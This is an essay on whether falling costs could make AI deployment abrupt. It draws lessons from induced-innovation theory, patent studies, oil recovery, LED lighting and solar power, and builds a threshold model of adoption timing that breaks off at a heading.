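# Cost thresholds and the timing of AI deployment: lessons from induced innovation, oil recovery, LED lighting and solar power

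## The question and the terms it needs

Many technologies work for years before they come into wide use, often because of their price. For example, a bakery could use a camera and computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, to check its ingredients for spoilage. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) consider whether a hypothetical bakery with five bakers would want such a system. Each baker earns $48,000 a year and spends roughly 6% of the job checking food, so the system could save about $14,000 a year in wages. Building, installing and maintaining it would cost far more, so the bakers would go on checking by eye.

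Much larger parts of AI may be in a similar position. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, wrote in September that people were barely using the capabilities of existing models, and used the term "capability overhang" for the difference between what the models can do and what almost anyone does with them. If cost is holding these uses back and keeps falling, use could jump within a few years without any new invention, once AI becomes cheaper than the work it replaces. A forecaster needs to know how likely that is. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, had already included capabilities that are costly to develop but cheap to run in a list of routes to rapid AI progress.

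Solar panels, LED lamps and methods for getting more oil out of old fields all worked before they were common, so their history is relevant to the question. Comparing these cases with AI requires terms that mean the same thing in each.

### Readiness, deployment and the time between them

Technical readiness is the point at which a technology works reliably outside the laboratory, whatever it costs. Deployment is its actual use in production or daily life, measured as a share of the uses it could serve. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its instructions to a language model that rates job tasks. The model estimates how much working time AI could save if the worker were fully trained and there were no cost, legal or organisational barriers. The instructions also list what the median employer would need in practice: gains that justify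 the expense, legal permission, and adequate data and computer systems.

AI deployment is hard to measure because the result depends on what is counted. The Federal Reserve (2026) put AI adoption at about 18% of US firms at the end of 2025. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the share to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. In the Federal Reserve's comparison, as reported by TechInformed, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. By early October 2026, the Census figure for all US businesses had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Yet the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which relies on data from the corporate-card company Ramp, reported that more than half of businesses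 were paying for an AI product in September.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week. These figures don't measure deployment in the strict sense, since a firm counts as a user whether it applies AI to one task or to a thousand.

A new survey question can look like a sudden change in AI use. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plotted the answers. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026. Because the question changed, the two figures are not comparable, and we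 cannot tell from them how much of the rise was real.

The deployment gap is the time between technical readiness and mass deployment. Its length depends heavily on the starting date chosen, as solar power shows. Scientists established the photovoltaic effect in the late 1870s. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954 and used a panel outdoors to power telephone lines in Georgia in 1955. Grid-connected solar power entered the German market in 1991, and Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, date its widespread use there to 2009. The gap is about 130 years counting from the discovery of the effect, 55 from the silicon cell, and 18 from entry into the German market. The 1955 panel comes closest to meeting the definition of readiness, but only for powering remote telephone lines. A technology can be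 ready for that use long before it is ready to supply a national grid.

The end point also varies between studies. Gross and colleagues found no agreed definition of widespread use in earlier work, where thresholds ranged from 1% to 50% of a market. They chose 20% of the highest recorded level of use. By that definition, the car took 69 years to reach widespread use in the United States, from its invention in 1885 to 1954, when the 53 million household vehicles first amounted to a fifth of the 258 million in use in 2014. It took this long because the number of cars kept growing for most of the twentieth century, which raised the threshold. Across 13 technologies, the median time from invention to widespread use was 32 years. That figure counts from the first laboratory test, so it overstates the deployment gap as defined here. The sample also excludes technologies that never caught on, since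 they have no end date to record.

A technology can spread quickly even after a long delay. The video cassette recorder took 19 years from its invention to reach the British market, but only eight more to come into widespread use there. The 10–90 time measures how fast a technology spreads. It is the number of years in which use rises from 10% to 90% of its eventual level. As a working convention, deployment is abrupt if its 10–90 time is about three years or less.

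The S-shaped logistic curve is a common description of how technologies spread. On this curve, the ratio of current users to future users (people who will adopt the technology but haven't yet) grows by the same factor every year. Between 10% and 90% adoption, that ratio rises 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. For this to happen in three years, the ratio must more than quadruple each year, which takes adoption from 10% to about a third after one year, about two thirds after two, and 90% after three.

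Gross and colleagues note that most energy technologies took several decades on the 10–90 measure. Benjamin Sovacool, an energy scholar who disputes the view that such changes are always slow, assembled ten transitions that took 1 to 16 years, including air conditioners, cookstoves and French nuclear power, according to Elektor's *How Long Will It Take?*. In response, Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) argued in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* that comparisons of speed need consistent measures, and that the quick cases were mostly substitutes for an older technology, technologies with a record in other markets, or products with an obvious benefit to the buyer.

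### Break-even prices and what moves them

A user's break-even price, or price threshold, is the price at which that user gains as much from the new technology as from the old. For the bakery it is the value of the labour saved:

5 bakers × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

A chain with 500 bakers doing the same checks could pay a hundred times as much, perhaps for nearly the same software. Svanberg and colleagues use the term "minimum viable scale" for the size of operation at which the average cost of the AI system equals the cost of equally capable human labour. Below that size, people are cheaper. A technology therefore has different thresholds for different users and tasks.

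Here *c* is what the technology costs a user each year, and *b* is that user's break-even price. Switching pays when *c* is less than *b*. Price can make switching pay by raising *b* or by lowering *c*, and the difference matters when drawing lessons from history.

*b* rises when the technology's product or its rival becomes more expensive. A higher oil price makes each extra barrel from an old field worth more, so a costly recovery method can become profitable without changing. Higher wages do the same for a labour-saving machine. Such changes can happen quickly, affect many users at once, and reverse. McMellon, of the publisher Elsevier, wrote in the trade press that the fall in oil prices in 2014 stopped almost all enhanced oil recovery. That is one industry commentator's judgement, but research budgets followed a similar course. According to the IAEE, an association of energy economists,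 US-based oil producers raised their research spending on oil and gas recovery as prices climbed in the late 1970s and cut it when prices weakened, then repeated the pattern around the price surge of 2000–2007. These budgets are evidence about invention, and so about induced innovation, the hypothesis that a change in relative prices steers invention towards saving whatever has become more expensive, but they don't show whether anyone used the inventions.

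*c* falls when the technology itself becomes cheaper, as LED lamps, solar panels and AI have. Such a fall is harder to undo, because the knowledge and the factories remain. It may also lead to further falls. Many products follow an experience curve, in which unit cost drops by a roughly fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, so early sales help make later units cheaper. A rise in the oil price does not lead to further rises in this way, because extra output from old fields tends, if anything, to lower the price and weaken the case for the next recovery project.

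Price-triggered deployment means wider use of a technology that already works, either because its own cost fell or because the price of its rival or its product rose. The two routes can coincide. For example, an employer might adopt AI because wages have risen and AI has become cheaper. But the forecast of abrupt AI deployment rests mainly on falling *c*. Oil is good evidence of how firms respond when *b* jumps, but weaker evidence about a technology whose own cost falls year after year.

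### The argument from history to AI

Solar panels and LED lamps worked, cost too much for most uses, became cheaper and then spread. AI that works but gets little use may be waiting for the same thing. To get from that resemblance to a forecast of abrupt deployment takes five premises:

1. The capability exists: AI already does the job reliably outside the laboratory.
2. Cost is the binding barrier: people who could use AI for the job refrain because it costs too much.
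3. The cost will fall below the threshold.
4. Many users have thresholds close together.
5. Nothing else slows those users down once the price is right.

If all five premises hold for a task, most of its potential users will switch within a few years of the crossing. The premises concern particular tasks and users, so the argument may succeed for translating manuals but fail for auditing accounts.

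Trials under ordinary working conditions are the best evidence of a capability, and demonstrations are weaker evidence. Mollick had one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5.1, reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's private library in three dimensions from videos, photographs and catalogues. The model placed about 5,000 identifiable books on the shelves, which Mollick thinks would have taken people weeks. But Mollick chose the project and knew enough about Eco to see where the model went wrong. Technical readiness requires dependable results for less skilled users doing more routine tasks.

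One way to find out whether cost is the binding barrier to using AI is to ask businesses. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) describes a Census survey supplement that asks them why they do not use it. Stated reasons can mislead, so behaviour matters too. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compares what different tasks cost Anthropic's business customers with how often those customers use its model Claude for them. Past delays can also have causes other than cost. In Britain, combined-cycle gas turbines, an efficient type of gas-fired power station, went from market introduction in 1990 to widespread use in 1995, the fastest such rise that Gross and colleagues recorded. A European restriction on burning gas for electricity had been in force from 1975 to 1990, and Britain was liberalising its electricity market as the restriction ended.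 Someone who saw only the dates of the rise could mistake it for the effect of a price threshold.

The evidence for the claim that cost will fall far enough consists of price records, forecasts and models of what a complete system costs. Published AI prices mostly reflect inference cost, the cost of running a trained model on a task. A complete system also has an integration cost, the one-off expense of fitting AI into a business's systems, data and ways of working, and a review cost, the cost of having people check and correct the output. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats automating a task and verifying the result as separate hurdles. Where results take years to appear, as in venture capital, verification can stay prohibitively expensive no matter how cheap the output becomes.

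The spread of the thresholds depends on how much wages, firm sizes and tasks vary. If the spread is wide, a steady fall in cost makes AI worthwhile for a few more users at a time, and deployment is gradual even if price is the only thing that matters. Cost models can estimate the spread. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that the share of computer-vision work worth automating rises substantially when one system serves the whole economy instead of a single firm. A supplier that sells AI as a service can divide its development costs among many customers, which may bring the bakery's threshold closer to the chain's. Data on use by firm size are less direct evidence. In Willison's chart, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the period to early October 2026, against 23.3% of those with one to four. Large firms may have lower costs per task, but they also have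 more tasks to try AI on and more specialists to set it up.

Evidence on other sources of delay comes from the 10–90 times of earlier technologies, from case histories of how workplaces reorganised around them, and from firms that have already bought AI. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively often describe a few teams of two or three people becoming ten to a hundred times more productive while the rest of the organisation struggles to coordinate with them. A further price cut would do little by itself to solve that coordination problem.

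## Induced innovation: the theory and its statistical tests

When energy or labour becomes more expensive, firms can buy existing equipment, and inventors can design something new. The theory of induced innovation is about the new designs. Economists have tested it mainly with patent data, and most tests find that prices influence what people invent. A forecaster interested in technologies that already work needs to know how much of this evidence applies to them.

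### Hicks's proposal and Salter's objection

The British economist John Hicks proposed the theory of induced innovation in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). He wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", meaning invention that uses less of whichever input has become relatively expensive. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins quote the passage in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999) and note that later writers often applied it to wages, predicting that higher wages lead to labour-saving inventions.

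Hicks claimed that changes in input prices lead to new inventions, as well as causing firms to switch inputs. When wages rise, a laundry might buy a bigger washing machine that was already on sale, which economists call factor substitution. Induced innovation means that the higher wages also lead to the development of new machines that need less labour.

In 1960 the Australian economist Wilfred Salter raised an objection that later theorists had to answer. He argued that a firm wants to reduce its total cost and does not care which input the saving comes from. Suppose a factory spends $60 on labour and $40 on energy for each unit it makes. An invention that saves $5 of labour per unit is worth as much to the factory as one that saves $5 of energy. If the price of energy doubles, the energy bill rises to $80 per unit, but saving $5 of labour is still worth as much as saving $5 of energy. On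 this reasoning, more expensive energy gives the factory no special reason to look for ways of saving energy.

The objection is correct about inventions that save the same number of dollars, but a price change also alters how much a given technical improvement saves. Using 10% less energy saved the factory $4 a unit before the price rise and saves $8 after it, while using 10% less labour saves $6 in both cases. If the two improvements are about equally hard to make, saving energy has become the better research project, even for a factory that cares only about total cost. The reply depends on how far research can reduce the use of each input, which the theorists of the 1960s tried to describe.

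### The innovation possibility frontier

In 1964 the economist Charles Kennedy introduced the innovation possibility frontier, a curve showing the combinations of savings that are within reach of a firm's research. Kennedy's inputs were labour and capital, but labour and energy work the same way. Let *l* be the percentage by which research cuts the labour needed per unit, and *e* the percentage by which it cuts the energy. More of one means less of the other. The firm then chooses the point on the frontier that reduces its unit cost the most:

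percentage fall in unit cost = (labour's share of cost × *l*) + (energy's share of cost × *e*)

The larger an input's share of cost, the more it pays to save that input. Suppose a factory's research frontier is *l*² + *e*² = 100, where *l* and *e* are the percentage cuts in the labour and energy used per unit of output. If each unit takes $60 of labour and $40 of energy, the best choice is to cut labour by 8.3% and energy by 5.5%. If the energy bill rises to $80, the best choice becomes 6% for labour and 8% for energy, which saves $10 a unit. The larger cut is now in energy, but the factory saves only 57 cents a unit more than the $9.43 it would have saved under its earlier plan. With a different frontier, the shift in research could be much larger or much smaller, so the theory is more reliable for predicting the direction of the shift than its size.

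In 1966 Syed Ahmad proposed another version of the idea, in which researchers at any moment could develop any of a large number of techniques, each using inputs in different proportions. The firm pays to develop the one that will be cheapest at the prices it expects, and can then adjust its inputs only within the limits of that technique. If energy later becomes more expensive, the firm makes what small adjustments it can, and its next round of research produces a technique that needs less energy. The new technique lags behind the price change because it takes time to develop, a delay that would not apply to a technique someone had already developed.

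The agricultural economists Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan applied the theory to farming in the United States and Japan between 1880 and 1960. American farmers had plenty of land and few workers, and inventors there concentrated on machines that let each worker farm more land. Japan had little land per worker, and its plant breeders concentrated on rice varieties that turned extra fertiliser into more grain per hectare. Small farmers cannot run research departments, so Hayami and Ruttan extended the theory to public institutions, arguing that farmers press government research stations to look for ways to save whatever is scarce. The two histories fit the theory well, but a comparison of two countries cannot easily show whether different prices led to different inventions or only led farmers to choose different techniques from those already available.

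William Nordhaus criticized the theory's foundations in his 1973 article *Some Skeptical Thoughts on the Theory of Induced Innovation*. The theory took the frontier as given. According to Popp's (1999) account of the criticism, in a draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, theorists had left out how the existing stock of knowledge comes about, so they could not account for how today's research affects tomorrow's. In the factory example, the theory would let the engineers cut energy use by 8% in every round of research forever. In reality, they would probably find the easy savings first, and the frontier would shift against them.

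Hans Binswanger's work in the 1970s addressed part of this problem by letting the productivity of research vary. According to *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003), his version implies that the response to a price depends on both how expensive the input has become and how much a dollar of research can still achieve. If research has diminishing returns, a lasting rise in the price of energy should produce a burst of energy research that fades while the price is still high.

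### Directed technical change

From the late 1990s onwards, Daron Acemoglu rebuilt the theory with models of directed technical change, in which inventors are businesses that develop whatever earns the most profit. In *Environmental policy and innovation*, Popp (2019) presents this work as a response to the complaint that the older theory lacked an account of individual behaviour. Popp singles out the models' addition of market size, alongside prices, as an influence on the direction of invention.

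Suppose an inventor can make either energy or labour more productive. If energy is expensive, an invention that gets more out of each unit is worth more. This is the price effect, and it is close to what Hicks had in mind. An invention is also worth more if people use a lot of the input it works with, because it then has more potential buyers. This market-size effect usually conflicts with the price effect, since firms use less of an input when it becomes scarce and expensive.

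Which effect wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It measures how easily firms can replace one input with another: if the relative price of energy rises by 1%, the amount of energy they use relative to labour falls by about σ%. In the basic model, with existing technology held fixed, the reward for making energy more productive, relative to the reward for making labour more productive, changes in proportion to

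(energy ÷ labour)^(−1/σ) × (energy ÷ labour)

The first term is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect. Their product is the relative amount spent on energy, so the result is close to Kennedy's rule that research follows cost shares. The table shows what happens if the supply of energy halves while the supply of labour stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Price effect | Market-size effect | Relative reward for making energy more productive |
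|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | × 4 | × 0.5 | × 2 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| 2 (easy to replace) | × 1.41 | × 0.5 | × 0.71 |

Scarcity leads to inventions that make the scarce input go further only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between that input and others, is below 1. If energy is hard to replace, with σ at 0.5 for example, halving its supply quadruples its price and doubles the incentive to invent ways of using it more efficiently. When energy is easy to replace, firms mostly switch to other inputs, and inventors work on those instead.

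The value of σ also depends on how long firms have had to adjust. Casey (2017) models directed technical change in US energy use, assuming that each piece of equipment needs a fixed amount of energy to run at full potential. In such a model, firms can do little about a price rise until they replace their equipment, so energy is hard to substitute at first and easier later. The price effect should therefore be strongest in the years just after a shock.

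### Tests with patents

Most statistical tests count patents. Inventors usually apply for a patent early in a project, so the application date gives a fair idea of when the research took place. The oil crisis that began in 1973 is the best-known case. Popp counts 10 US patents for solar energy with application dates in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975.

The published version of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) measured the effect of prices more generally, using US patent data from 1970 to 1994 for 11 energy technologies. Popp measured invention in each technology by its share of all successful domestic patent applications. A share is more reliable than a count because a change in patent law can raise or lower the number of patents in every field at once. Popp also controlled for the quality of the knowledge available to inventors, estimated from how often later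 patents cited earlier ones.

The long-run elasticity was 0.354, so a lasting 1% rise in energy prices eventually raises energy's share of patents by about 0.35%. Inventors respond to prices over several years, with each year's price counting 0.829 times as much as the following year's. On that pattern, 61% of the full effect arrives within five years (1 − 0.829⁵) and 85% within ten. This is a quick response for energy technology, though the more than twentyfold rise in solar patents in three years is far from typical.

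Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp also found that newer energy patents were less likely to attract citations, which suggests that each one gave later inventors less to build on. Both findings fit Binswanger's prediction of a burst of innovation that fades. They also partly support Nordhaus's criticism. In the 1999 draft, the usefulness of existing knowledge changed patenting by about 6.8% in an average year, and energy prices changed it by about 3.4%.

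In the same draft, Popp separated technologies that supply energy, such as solar power, from technologies that save it in factories and buildings. Patents for the supply technologies responded strongly to the current year's energy price, with an elasticity of about 1.1, but did not rise further in response to the previous year's price. New research can hardly produce results that fast. Popp suggested that the know-how for many of these technologies had existed before the crisis, and that inventors took some of it "off the shelf" once high prices made it worth bringing to market. If so, part of the apparent wave of invention came from ideas that already existed but had not been used. Popp did not trace individual inventions to check this, and the combined estimates changed before publication, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

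A price change can lead to more patents because existing specialists work harder on a problem or because new people take it up. *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) separated these two effects. It used the patent records of 873,256 people who had worked on electricity generation to examine how patents for renewable and nuclear power responded to the price of natural gas. Expensive gas makes these alternatives more attractive, and its price varies a good deal between countries because gas is costly to transport.

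In any such comparison, causation could also run the other way, because better solar panels could reduce demand for gas and so lower its price. Dugoua and Gerarden therefore repeated the analysis using only the price changes that came from the shale gas boom, which made gas much cheaper in North America from 2009 but not elsewhere until several years later. Their main estimates of the elasticity were about 0.5 after one year, and the shale estimates ranged from about 0.2 to 1.0 depending on how they counted patents. The main estimate over three years was 0.64.

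They then estimated the effect of a lasting 54% rise in gas prices, equivalent to a carbon price of $51 a tonne. Over ten years, it would produce about 26% more clean-electricity patents than if patenting had continued at its 2014 rate. Inventors who already had clean patents would supply 71% of the increase, people who had never patented anything 23%, and inventors moving from fossil fuels and energy efficiency about 6%. Inventors from outside energy would add nothing measurable. Yet inventors with no earlier clean patent had produced about half of all clean patents, so many new people do enter the field, but mostly for reasons other than the price of gas. Specialisation may be one obstacle to switching, since only about a tenth of energy inventors worked on both clean and other energy technologies.

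The response is weaker for minerals such as lithium, cobalt and the rare earths. *Induced Innovation in Critical Mineral Saving Technologies* (Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2026) began with 3.2 million inventions in patent applications to the European Patent Office between 1978 and 2020. About 145,000 mentioned one of the minerals on its list. A search for phrases about reducing, replacing or recycling the mineral narrowed these to 1,994, and reading them one by one left 765 that were actually meant to save it.

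Bastianin and colleagues grouped the minerals into 20 categories and found a long-run price elasticity of 0.166 for mineral-saving patents, which only just passed a lenient test of statistical significance. Most of the response came in the third year after a price change. The elasticity was higher after 2000, at 0.319, and higher still for rare earths. Patents that simply used the minerals did not respond, nor did a comparison group of 6,246 patents for recycling and efficient processing. These results are good support for Hicks, whose claim was about the direction of invention rather than the total amount.

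The size of the effect is much less certain. A new product, such as the electric car, can raise mineral prices by increasing demand and also lead to more invention. Bastianin and colleagues therefore made a second estimate using only price changes that followed from energy costs in the countries where the minerals are mined. This raised the elasticity to 1.38. If prices doubled, the share of mineral-related patents aimed at saving minerals would rise from about 2% to 2.5% on the first estimate and to 5.2% on the second. The researchers treat the larger estimate as an upper bound and describe the overall effect as modest.

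Research on cars has produced a similar spread. Popp's 2019 review reports an elasticity of 0.238 between oil prices and US patents for energy-efficient cars from 1980 to 1999. A study of car makers worldwide found an elasticity of about 0.98 for electric and hybrid vehicles, and between 0.4 and 0.6 when it included more efficient petrol engines. Some of the variation comes from which patents researchers count. Popp's review also describes how Bruns and Kalthaus used the search methods of 51 papers to count solar patents in 306 ways. The largest count was 243 times the smallest. When they repeated two earlier studies with these counts, the direction of the effects stayed the same but their size varied. The evidence that prices influence invention is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any single elasticity.

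### Tests with products on sale

Newell and colleagues studied appliances that American households could buy, rather than patents, which may never lead to a product. They used Sears catalogues and other public records to collect the prices and features of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters, covering various periods between 1958 and 1993.

At any given time, a manufacturer can build a cheap air conditioner that uses a lot of electricity or a more expensive one that uses less. Newell and colleagues estimated this trade-off for each product and followed it over the years. The average model on sale could become more efficient for three reasons:

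- Manufacturers learn to make every model with fewer resources.
- Efficiency becomes cheaper to add, compared with the product's other costs.
- Manufacturers choose to sell more of the efficient models that they already know how to make.

Only the first two require new technology. Newell and colleagues call the third "model substitution".

Energy prices had no detectable effect on the overall rate of technical progress. They did make efficiency cheaper to add in air conditioners, but not in water heaters. This part of the analysis used energy prices from three years earlier, because manufacturers needed a year and a half to two years to redesign a single model and longer for a whole product line.

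Energy prices also affected which feasible models went on sale, but for room air conditioners and water heaters the effect was clear only after the government required labels showing how much energy each model used. Before labelling, the estimated response for room air conditioners was almost zero. Buyers who cannot see what a product costs to run have little reason to pay more for an efficient one, so manufacturers have little reason to offer one. Makers of central air conditioners, however, responded to energy prices without any labels. Newell and colleagues speculate that people take more care over such a large purchase.

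Newell and colleagues used their model to estimate how much of the improvement in efficiency came from energy prices, comparing actual history with one in which prices had stayed at their 1973 level. Room air conditioners became 29.7% more efficient between 1973 and 1993, and higher prices accounted for 28% of that improvement, though the margin of error is wide enough to include no effect. The share was 27% for central air conditioners, whose data end in 1988, and 46% for water heaters. Efficiency standards explained a further 24% of the gain for room air conditioners and 68% for water heaters. Much of the progress in air conditioners was unrelated to prices or regulation.

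The water heaters are the most useful case for a forecaster. Energy prices had no measurable effect on what engineers could build, yet they account for nearly half of the gain in efficiency. Most of this price-related gain must have come from manufacturers offering designs that were already feasible. This is some of the best statistical evidence that a price change can bring existing technology to market. It does not measure deployment, because each model in the catalogue counted once regardless of how many units Sears sold.

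The table compares the estimated effects of a lasting 10% price rise across the four studies, calculated from their elasticities. The figures for room air conditioners and water heaters apply to the period after labelling began.

| Study | What became more expensive | What the researchers measured | Elasticity | Effect of a 10% price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popp | Energy | Energy technologies' share of US patent applications | 0.354 | +3.4% |
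| Dugoua and Gerarden | Natural gas | Clean-electricity patents by existing clean inventors | 0.642 | +6.3% |
| Bastianin and colleagues | Critical minerals | Mineral-saving share of mineral-related patents | 0.166 | +1.6% |
| Newell and colleagues | Electricity | Average efficiency of room air conditioners on sale | 0.87 | +8.6% |
| Newell and colleagues | Electricity | Average efficiency of central air conditioners on sale | 0.73 | +7.2% |
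| Newell and colleagues | Natural gas | Average efficiency of gas water heaters on sale | 0.14 | +1.3% |

An elasticity below 1 means the response is smaller in percentage terms than the change in price. None of these studies shows a threshold at which invention suddenly increases sharply, but their statistical models assume a smooth relationship, so the studies were not well suited to finding one.

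### What the wider literature covers

These studies are typical of a large body of research. In *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems* (2021), Grubb, Drummond and colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers on energy and related technologies. They found that higher energy prices, carbon prices and policies that create a market for a technology all led to more patents in industry, electricity and transport, with few exceptions. They also found that innovation tends to continue in the direction it has already taken, since new work builds on old. The review included only peer-reviewed articles in English, and journals may be less willing to publish studies that find no effect, so the evidence is probably somewhat more mixed than the review suggests.

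Most papers in the review are of two kinds. Some link prices or policies to patents but do not follow the patents through to cheaper or better products. Others link cumulative production to falling costs, as experience curves do, but do not directly test which causes which. Grubb and colleagues concluded from other evidence that large-scale use mostly drives costs down rather than the reverse. They deliberately left out studies of how prices affect the simple spread of a technology, so even this large review offers little on the step from a working product to mass use.

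They do distinguish two stages of deployment, which helps with the later cases. In the first, a government pays for large-scale use of a technology before it is competitive, as several did with solar power. In the second, if costs fall far enough, the technology's own price attracts new users without special support. The first stage can create the conditions for the second, and both count as deployment here.

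Energy may also be a poor guide to the speed of invention in software. According to Grubb and colleagues, companies in information technology and pharmaceuticals typically spend 10–15% of their turnover on research and development, while energy suppliers have traditionally spent less than 1%. A software company can often charge more for a new product, but the builder of a new power station cannot, because the station sells the same electricity as an old one. AI developers might therefore respond to a change in prices faster than the inventors of the 1970s did, though none of these elasticities was measured in AI.

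### Inducing invention and triggering deployment

The economist Joseph Schumpeter divided technological change into three stages: invention (the creation of a new possibility), innovation (its commercial introduction) and diffusion (its gradual adoption by firms and households). The same change in price can cause either induced innovation, which covers the first two stages, or price-triggered deployment, which belongs to the third.

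Suppose a device costs a factory $1,000 a year and saves 5,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it saves $750, which is its break-even price, so the factory doesn't buy it. If electricity rises to 25 cents, the break-even price rises to $1,250, and the existing device is worth installing at once. If electricity rises only to 18 cents, the break-even price is $900, which is still below the device's cost. But the manufacturer may now see a market within reach, and if five years of engineering bring the cost down to $850, the factory will buy the device. Only this second case involves induced innovation, because the higher electricity price led the manufacturer to develop a cheaper device.

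Popp's 2003 paper roughly compares the two routes in energy-intensive industries. In the short run, technology invented in response to a price change accounted for about a third of the resulting change in energy use. Factor substitution, which includes switching to equipment already available, accounted for the other two thirds. In a simulation of a 10% energy tax, Popp (1998) found that the savings from induced innovation became much larger than those from substitution in the long run, because inventions accumulate. Both results rest on matching patents to the industries likely to use them and estimating how fast the knowledge spread, rather than on observing the equipment in use.

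Direct studies of adoption find that energy prices matter but are not the only factor. Popp's paper cites research by Rose and Joskow showing that US electric utilities were more likely to adopt fuel-saving technology when fuel was expensive. It also cites work by Jaffe and Stavins, which found that higher energy prices led builders to use more insulation in new homes, but that the cost of installing it had a larger effect. Lowering the installation cost of an existing technology may therefore increase adoption more than raising the price of the resource it saves.

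Solar power shows how long deployment can lag behind patenting. US patents for it rose more than twentyfold between 1972 and 1975, as the theory predicts when energy prices rise rapidly. Yet widespread use in Germany came only in 2009, more than thirty years later, so the surge in patents was not a sign of imminent deployment. The patents may still have contributed to the cheaper panels that people eventually bought. But a patent count does not include the cost of a panel, the price of the electricity it competes with, or the number of buyers for whom the two are close.

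For AI that already works, the theory is most informative about the inventions that help businesses use it. A business may be able to afford a model's inference cost but not the costs of integration and review. Cheaper AI can encourage other companies to work on reducing those costs, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) helps predict when it will. Suppose the price of AI halves relative to wages. If businesses can easily replace labour with AI (σ = 2), their spending on AI doubles relative to labour, and so does the relative reward for making AI more useful. If AI is a poor substitute for labour (σ = 0.5), relative spending on AI falls by 29%, and inventors have more reason to work on making people productive. The value of σ surely differs between tasks, and it may rise as the tools improve.

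Such inventions could lower integration and review costs over several years, so that a task reaches its cost threshold long after the model was ready. How abruptly use would then grow depends on how many businesses have similar thresholds, which the theory of induced innovation does not predict.

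## Models of adoption when a cost falls below a threshold

When a technology's cost falls smoothly, its use can stay low for decades and then jump, or it can climb gradually over a generation. The outcome depends largely on how much break-even prices differ among users.

### A threshold for every user

Suppose a technology costs the same for everyone, and each potential user adopts it as soon as that cost falls below their break-even price. Deployment at any date is then the share of potential users whose break-even price is above the current cost.

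If every user has the same break-even price, use jumps from zero to 100% when the cost reaches that price, even if the cost has been falling by a steady 20% a year. If break-even prices differ, users switch at different times as the cost falls, so use rises gradually.

Wages, workloads and firm sizes all affect a user's break-even price, and their effects multiply. It is therefore reasonable to assume that break-even prices are log-normally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Let *s* be the standard deviation of those logarithms, and let *g* be the amount by which the logarithm of the cost falls each year. The value of *g* is 0.22 if the cost falls by 20% a year, 1.61 if it falls fivefold and 2.30 if it falls tenfold.

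The middle 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre. Use therefore reaches 10% when the logarithm of the cost is 1.28*s* above the centre, and 90% when it is 1.28*s* below. The distance between these points is 2.56*s*, and the cost covers *g* of it each year, so

10–90 time ≈ 2.56 × *s* ÷ *g*

Suppose the median user would pay $1,000 a year and *s* is 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration. A tenth of users would pay more than about $6,800, and a tenth less than about $150, so the cost must fall 47-fold for use to rise from 10% to 90%. This range is narrower than the hundredfold gap between the break-even prices of the chain with 500 bakers and the bakery with five. If the cost falls 20% a year, the rise in use takes about 17 years. It takes 2.4 years if the cost falls fivefold each year and 1.7 years if it falls tenfold, and both count as abrupt deployment.

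The table gives the 10–90 time in years for four values of the spread.

| Spread of break-even prices (*s*) | Fall in cost needed to go from 10% to 90% | Cost falls 20% a year | Cost halves each year | Cost falls fivefold each year | Cost falls tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.9-fold | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.6-fold | 5.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 47-fold | 17.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
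| 2.5 | about 600-fold | 28.7 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

A tenfold rate of cost decline is extreme for most technologies, but *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as claiming that the cost of using a given level of AI is falling that fast.

The length of the deployment gap also depends on the technology's starting cost. Suppose it first costs 100 times what the median user would pay, and the cost falls by 20% a year. With a spread of 0.25, use reaches 10% after 19 years and 90% less than three years later. With a spread of 1.5, it reaches 10% after 12 years and 90% after 29. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from a long delay alone whether use will jump or climb slowly.

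### The mechanical reaper

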